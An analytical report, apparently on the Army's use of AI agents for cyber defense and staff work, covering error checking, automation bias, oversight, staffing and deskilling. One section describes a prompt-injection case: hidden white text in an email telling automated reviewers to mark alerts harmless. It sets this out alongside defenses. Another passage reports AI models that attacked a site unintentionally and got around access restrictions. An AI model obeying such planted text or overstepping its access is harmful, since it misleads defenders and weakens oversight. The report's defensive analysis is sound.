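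The staff asked the AI how an enemy might defeat their plans. This is safer than having the same model write the plans, since a foolish plan might reach a battalion but officers can quickly dismiss a foolish objection.

### The Donovan war game

An Army War College test a year earlier found a similar weakness, which is documented in more detail. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a weeklong classified war game in May 2025 that used Donovan, a generative AI system from Scale AI. When planners asked for figures such as movement times, Donovan guessed an answer from its data instead of calculating one. It also couldn't reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable.

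Movement tables are mostly simple arithmetic. A column of 100 vehicles spaced 50 meters apart is about 5 kilometers long. At 40 kilometers an hour, the first vehicle covers 120 kilometers in three hours and the last arrives seven and a half minutes later, not counting halts. But a staff makes dozens of these calculations for routes that cross, and a plausible guess that is 20 minutes off can put two columns on the same bridge at once.

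Donovan did not improve after the game. The Pentagon program that paid for the licenses could not fund further development, so Scale AI had little reason to fix the problems the planners had found. The company doesn't appear to have replied publicly, and there is no public retest.

Newer models are much better at mathematics, and an agent can pass a calculation to ordinary software, so the arithmetic errors are probably fixable by now. Judging terrain is harder. Bell's comments, made a year after the war game, suggest that experienced officers still didn't trust models to do it.

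Most cyber paperwork depends heavily on accurate counts and little on terrain. A compliance report has to state how many machines have a flaw and how many of those the staff have patched. If the model estimates 412 when the inventory lists 431, the sentence will still look correct. A builder at Fort Campbell could avoid this by having a short script count the machines and letting the model write only the text around the numbers.

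Wilcox and Pfaff object to using AI in ways that take people out of planning, since officers learn much of what they need to know about an operation by planning it. They are not against the technology, and used Gemini on GenAI.mil to write their article's abstract, which they then edited lightly.

### False findings

A cyber agent can report something that never happened. In the earlier example of the supply clerk's account, it might write that the laptop contacted a foreign address at 2:14 a.m. when the logs contain no such event, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording that the sentence was false.

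The usual safeguard is to make the agent cite a log record for every finding. A simple program can then confirm in seconds that each record exists and that the time and address match. This check catches invented events but not bad reasoning. The agent may cite a genuine record that shows only a laptop fetching a software update, so an analyst still has to read each one. At three minutes each, 40 findings would take two hours to review.

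False alarms can take much longer. In a network with 10,000 unusual logins a day, perhaps one is hostile. If an agent catches that one and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it raises about 100 false alarms, so about 99 percent of its alarms are wrong even though it judged 99 percent of the logins correctly. At five minutes each, checking the alarms takes more than eight hours a day, a full-time job for one analyst.

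A missed intrusion is harder to catch because the agent reports nothing for staff to check. Staff can review a random sample of the records that the agent marked harmless. Reading 100 a day at a minute each would add an hour and forty minutes of work, and they would still usually miss a single hostile login among 10,000 records. Sampling is more likely to reveal a type of event that the agent regularly misclassifies.

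### Reviewers who stop checking

All of these checks work only if someone keeps doing them. Suppose an agent drafts a weekly report and makes a serious mistake in one draft in 50. A reviewer who reads every line will find about one serious mistake a year. After six clean months, most people would start to skim, and the mistake could easily come in a week when the reviewer is busy. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

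A second signature doesn't help much if the second person trusts the first. A better check is to occasionally plant a known fault in the draft and see whether the reviewer finds it. Preparing the fault takes perhaps half an hour.

Staff can also occasionally do the whole job by hand to check that they still can, but this reduces the time saved. If a unit did every tenth run of a 100-hour workflow manually and the other nine in 15 hours each, the average would rise to 23.5 hours, and the saving would fall from 85 percent to 76.5 percent.

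Bell did something like this with his infantry. After watching a squad leader use a radio to call a team leader about ten meters away, he had units do the first runs of every live-fire exercise without digital systems and add the technology afterwards. He didn't mention a similar rule for the staff sections that used the bots, where it would have been just as useful.

### Hostile instructions in the data

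A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. It usually uses context to tell them apart, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in the material, a technique called prompt injection.

Cyber defense is unusually exposed to this because attackers write some of the text that defenders have to read. They choose the subject lines of their emails, the names of their files and sometimes the usernames that appear in a log. In the email the supply clerk opened, the attacker might have used white text on a white background to claim that the security team had cleared the message and that any automated reviewer should mark related alerts as harmless. An agent reading the email would see that text even though the clerk wouldn't.

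If the agent only writes text, the result is a misleading report. An agent that can act might close the alerts or send network details to an address the attacker supplied.

Builders can label outside text as untrusted and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. This helps, but an attacker may still get through, so limiting what the agent can do is a more dependable safeguard. For example, one agent can read the suspicious emails but have no ability to change anything, and pass on its findings in a fixed form, such as a time, an address and a risk score. A second agent or a person, who never sees the emails, decides what to do. The fixed form leaves little room for a hidden command, though the attacker may still influence the score.

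Separating reading from acting adds little time once a unit has set it up, but having a person approve each action adds more. Approving thirty actions at four minutes each takes two hours of labor, and the delay can be worse than the labor. If the approving officer takes 40 minutes to respond at night, an intruder has that long to copy files.

Nothing public shows which of these safeguards the Fort Campbell agent has, or whether the 15 hours include the time they take. The risk from hostile text is low if the agent compares a regulation with the division's own inventory, since outsiders write neither, but much higher if it reads emails or logs.

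### Agents as targets

Hidden text is only one way to attack an agent. Someone who steals its login gets whatever access it has, which for a defensive agent could include logs from the whole network. Someone who can edit its reference files can do damage that is harder to notice. For example, deleting one server from the inventory would keep that server out of every compliance report the agent writes.

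Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, raised this problem with the companies interested in Project Griffin. Lawrence quotes him as worrying about "a bunch of agents roaming around" that are vulnerable: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." The Army therefore wanted a system that treats the network as already compromised and keeps a complete record of every action. Investigators need such a record to tell an agent's own mistakes from actions an intruder caused.

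Sok was thinking of a recent attack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a machine learning company. He called it a "reality check" and pointed out that the attack was unintended. An adversary would be trying to cause that kind of harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In these cases, Claude ran commands through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form or got around access restrictions. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal in all of them.

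Running costs are a security problem too. Eubank, the head of ARCYBER, warned that without better governance of AI, "we're going to price ourselves out of business," DefenseScoop reports. He also said the command would never have enough computing power.

An attacker could deliberately raise the agent's bill by setting off extra alerts. If an agent reads 10,000 alerts a day at 3,000 tokens each, and the model costs $5 per million tokens, the bill is $150 a day. A hundred times as many alerts would raise it to $15,000 a day. A spending cap would protect the budget but could switch off the agent during an attack. Cheaper conventional software can remove duplicate alerts before they reach the model, which is one reason to keep it alongside the agent.

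### Who holds the risk

In August, Eubank said that at ARCYBER "humans are all responsible for risk" and that the command had not let any agent take on risk by itself. He described a daily meeting where his staff set limits for the agents and ask whether a human or an agent should answer for each risk. For now, the answer is always a human. Ceder reports that in October every team of agents still checked in with a human team each day.

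The limits come from what the Army has learned about human operators. A new agent starts with basic work, and the command loosens its limits in stages as it improves. According to Lawrence, Eubank said none of the agents had "strayed" so far and credited the tight framework around them. That is encouraging for a program that was then about six months old. But an agent can stay within its limits and still overlook an intruder, so the command also needs to know how often its agents are wrong.

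"Humans" also leaves open which person answers for an error. The soldier who wrote the instructions, the analyst who reviewed the output, the officer who approved it and the commander could each blame another. ARCYBER at least has a governance board that decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, but no public account mentions a similar board at the 101st. The simplest rule for a division would be that whoever signs the product answers for it, as before. This is fair only if the signer has enough time to check the product, so a unit that cuts a job to 15 hours should decide how many of those hours are for the signer's review.

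The rule is harder to follow when agents work quickly. If an agent makes 200 decisions in an hour and each needs three minutes of review, people need ten hours to review that hour of work. ARCYBER could hire more reviewers, check only a sample, or let agents take some kinds of action without review. Eubank called the balance a "delicate dance" because agents move so much faster than people.

### The case for letting agents act

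Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argues that the Army will be at a disadvantage if it doesn't use AI as its adversaries do. In the April exercise's scenario, thousands of autonomous attacks arrived at once, far more than analysts could read about or approve responses to. Pugh also acknowledges that autonomous agents in cyberspace raise unsettled policy and legal questions.

Neither side of this argument has to be right about every action. An agent should act before a person has looked if the expected damage from waiting is greater than the expected cost of acting by mistake. If p is the chance that an alert is real, D is the extra damage done while waiting and C is the cost of an unnecessary action, this means

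p > C / (C + D)

The figures in this example are invented. If cutting off the clerk's laptop by mistake wastes 2 hours of work and waiting lets an intruder do 100 hours of damage, the agent should act whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 2 percent. Mistakenly shutting down a server that a whole brigade needs that day might waste 400 hours, which would raise the threshold to 80 percent if waiting still did 100 hours of damage.

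The Army's planned undo function would lower C. If staff could restore the server quickly enough to reduce the time lost to a mistake to 20 hours, the threshold would drop to about 17 percent. But undo can't recover a deadline that the brigade missed in the meantime.

The formula also shows why an agent has to be accurate before it is allowed to act on its own. In the example with 10,000 logins, only about 1 percent of alarms were real, too few to justify cutting off even the laptop. The agent would first need more evidence, such as the suspicious email from two days earlier. The formula assumes that a person would make the right decision after the delay, though a tired officer at 2 a.m. may not.

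So the case for autonomy is strongest for quick, reversible steps on single machines, when measured error rates support it. The Army hasn't published such rates for its agents. Until it has them, ARCYBER's caution seems sensible, though it slows the work somewhat.

### Outside audits

There seems to be no public audit of GenAI.mil. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report reviews Responsible AI, the program CDAO oversees to make the Pentagon's AI systems safe and trustworthy.

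The office in charge of the program had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, reports that the office was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The council that coordinates the program across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 planned lines of work were incomplete in April 2026.

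GAO also reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI in February. A month later, staff began making tens of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, far too many for a three-person office to examine one by one.

GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, about one use of AI each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. But four said no requirements for their chosen system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would monitor the system's output continuously, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten hand-picked cases can't represent the whole department, but the uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying because an agent that passed its tests in November may behave differently after the next model update.

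The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had already urged federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. The Donovan war game shows why applying such lessons matters, since the planners had identified the faults but the contract included no money to fix them.

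In a memo of 29 June, the Pentagon's inspector general also opened a review of what the department has done about AI recommendations from five earlier evaluations (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026). One of them, from November 2024, examined how CDAO governs and buys AI. That was a year before GenAI.mil opened, and the memo doesn't mention the site, although it allows the evaluators to change the review's scope. They could learn a lot by testing a random sample of the most widely shared agents on old cases with known answers, and asking the units that use them who checks the results.

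## What the saved hours mean for staffing and skills

The 101st's cyber staff could use the 85 hours to run the workflow more often, do other duties or work shorter days. The Army could also decide that it needs fewer cyber staff. Nothing public shows which of these has happened at Fort Campbell.

### Where the hours could go

The effect on staffing depends largely on how often the workflow runs. If it runs weekly, saving 85 hours each time frees the working time of just over two people. If it runs once a year, the saving is about two weeks of one person's time, which is too little to justify cutting a post.

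If the workflow is a compliance check, the best use of the saved time may be to run it more often. A section that checks once a month used to spend 100 hours on each check. With the agent, it could check every week for about 65 hours a month and find an unpatched computer within days instead of weeks. Officials rarely mention this option, perhaps because it lowers the saving from 85 percent to 35 percent.

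Officials mostly say that AI frees people for other duties. Jacob Glassman, the Pentagon research official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that it frees service members for training and other important tasks, and Collins reports that Emil Michael says it frees workers for higher-value tasks. Neither gives an example of what anyone did with the time. Ten people who each gain eight and a half hours can easily lose them to email and meetings, so a commander who wants more training has to schedule it.

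No official seems to have proposed shorter workdays. Soldiers get no overtime pay, so sending them home earlier would not save the Army money, though it might persuade some of them to stay in the service.

The 101st can't cut posts by itself, because the Army sets the number in each division. ARCYBER's planned Cyber Protection Team of AI agents could eventually replace some people. But the Pentagon is short of cyber staff, so agents would probably fill empty posts first.

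### Agents for missing staff

The Pentagon cut its civilian workforce before the AI agents arrived. The Deferred Resignation Program let civilian employees resign in 2025 while staying on the payroll for some months. DefenseScoop reports that 59 percent of the Defense Department staff who left in the second half of that year had accepted such an offer. In 2025, about 378,000 people left the federal agencies that GAO examined and 127,000 joined. GAO has since recommended that the Pentagon plan how to share the lessons of its own cuts, and the department agreed.

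"We lost some really, really good people," Glassman said of the departures at a conference on 23 April 2026. He expected the pressure on staffing to continue, and the war with Iran was adding to the department's work almost every day. He said generative AI was helping the remaining staff cope and that they had already built 100,000 agents.

That explanation fits headquarters offices better than the 101st. The program was for civilians, so it can't explain any gaps among the division's soldiers. But some civilians at Fort Campbell's network enterprise center may have taken the offer.

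The 100,000 agents are also weaker evidence of a lighter workload than they sound. Glassman said that staff had built them, whereas Collins makes the bigger claim that the Pentagon "deployed" them to ease the workload. If regular use means one session every working day, or 25 in five weeks, the 1.1 million sessions that Breaking Defense reported for about that period could account for at most 44,000 agents in regular use, and the real number was probably far lower. A count of the agents that someone other than their maker still uses after three months would be more useful.

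Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains. He compared the problem to measuring how much people gained by switching from typewriters to Microsoft Word. That is a fair point about a department of some three million people, but an office that lost four of its 12 staff can still count the cases it closed each month before they left, after they left, and after the remaining staff began using an agent.

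### Reports to Congress

Glassman's example was the AI-written report to Congress that the team behind it had called its best in five years. He had told the team to do what it could because he didn't want to tell Congress there would be no report. An AI draft doesn't have to be very good to be better than no report.

In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026), Michael describes loading the source papers into an AI tool and getting in five hours a report "that would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time". That is a cut of 97.5 percent, larger than the one at Fort Campbell. He didn't name the report, and the 200 hours sound like an estimate.

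Rogelberg cites GAO data showing that the number of reports Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. If each of the 2020 reports took 200 hours, they would occupy about 140 people full time.

A report that is easier to write may not be better checked. Checking 100 factual statements against their sources at five minutes each would take more than eight hours, so Michael's five hours couldn't include checking them all. The staff who used to write the report also learned the subject by doing so, and could answer questions from congressional aides. Congress uses these reports to oversee the department, so an error could cause lawmakers to miss the Pentagon's mistakes.

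Many of the 200 hours may have gone into formatting and chasing contributions, so a slow report isn't necessarily a careful one. An office could spend 40 hours on checking and still save 155. But an office that turned to AI because it had lost staff may not have anyone to do the checking. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department sees this problem there.

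### AI as a training requirement

Staff who check an agent's work need to understand the work and the agent. On 17 November 2026, Mark Gorak, who oversees the cyber workforce in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, said all of the Pentagon's cybersecurity roles would have AI "as a fundamental requirement in training". Vincent reports that the department now defines 79 cyber positions, three more than a year earlier. The requirement should therefore apply to the people who run and protect a division's network, as well as to specialists at ARCYBER.

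Gorak did not explain what they must learn or by when. The training could be an hour on writing prompts or a course on finding false statements in an agent's report. Only the course would do much to protect the 101st from a bad draft. More detail may come at the department's cyber workforce summit in April 2027.

He was more specific about hiring, saying the Pentagon wants to put applicants in a cyber range, a closed practice network, and test them on the tasks of the job under a strict time limit. Applicants may use AI during the test. This should predict performance better than a résumé does, but an applicant could pass by accepting a model's correct answers without checking them. The testers could add an AI report with two planted errors and see whether the applicant finds them.

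Gorak also said that the department was 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, those missing people would provide 48 million hours of work. Agents would have to save 85 hours about 565,000 times a year to make up for the shortage.

### How juniors learn the job

An analyst who has spent 100 hours on a compliance report knows which battalion's inventory is always out of date and which patches fail on old laptops. That knowledge helps her spot a wrong line in an agent's draft. Her successor may see only the 15-hour version. With the usual turnover, by 2029 the section may have nobody left who has done the work by hand.

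*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that if AI does all the basic vulnerability scans, ticket sorting and log analysis, newcomers across the field will lose the work that senior experts learned from.

Agents are likely to take over that routine work first. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organizations who work in security operations centers, the teams that watch networks for attacks. Most valued language models for repetitive tasks such as writing reports, and most rejected them for detecting and analyzing incidents. As they handed more work to the models, their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks that staff would miss by relying on the models too much. The interviews began in January 2025, so some of these opinions are about much weaker models. But if people are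 to keep doing the analysis, they will still need training for it.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The date determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

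In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Other things also changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies of the kind studied. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of cases, a lower rate than they had achieved before without it. Their attention may have slipped in general, or fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex,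 but they couldn't rule out other differences between the two groups of patients.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found none. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but the trial couldn't show that they kept the gain.

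Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary, since those doctors did the unassisted colonoscopies while still using AI on other days. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, and growing experience may have made up for any skill they lost.

Cyber staff differ from both groups. Doctors who use AI still perform the whole examination, so they keep practising. An analyst who only reviews an agent's report gets much less practice and might lose more skill. But the analyst can recheck an inventory as often as necessary, whereas a doctor has to notice a polyp as it passes.

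### Learning with AI

The doctors had already learned their job, so experiments on learning are a better guide to what happens to new soldiers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several, with mixed results. Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster. In Contractor and Reyes's supervised study of 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later.

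How people used the AI may explain the difference. In the second study, those who asked it for explanations kept their gains, while those who had it write text lost theirs once they no longer had the AI. The engineers who handed over the work also learned less than those who stayed involved. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the keener learners may have asked for more explanations.

With little extra effort, a unit could help junior staff learn by having its agent show the rule and the record behind each finding, and by asking them to explain some of the findings to a supervisor. If the agent only delivers a finished report, junior staff can more easily use it without learning anything.

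### Time for harder work

Analysts don't always build expertise by doing routine work. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a research survey, describes entry-level analysts burning out and leaving because the work is monotonous and the pressure is high. Those who quit after a year of sorting alerts don't become senior experts. Automating the routine work would free analysts for complex investigations and threat hunting, the search for intruders that no alarm has detected.

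Some evidence suggests that people use AI to take on harder work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Of these, 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9 percent described doing work that had previously been beyond them. These are the developers' own accounts, and Microsoft sells AI tools, but the answers are plausible. A soldier who can't write a database query could now ask an agent for one and look into something that used to require a specialist.

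Choudhuri also found that AI can supply a skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so the person has to provide the judgment. This limit applies to the 101st, where a junior with no experience reading logs may be able to start a threat hunt with an agent's help but still not recognize a wrong answer.

Training can replace some of the lost experience. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study of training for security analysts, notes that skill with a particular tool can fade once an analyst stops using it. It therefore uses realistic incidents to teach analysts how to reason through an investigation. At a division, each newcomer could work through one old case by hand and then compare the result with the agent's. If each case takes 100 hours and six people arrive in a year, the training would take 600 hours. An agent that saves 85 hours every week would save 4,420 hours a year, far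 more than the training requires. One that runs monthly would save only 1,020, and the training would use more than half of that.
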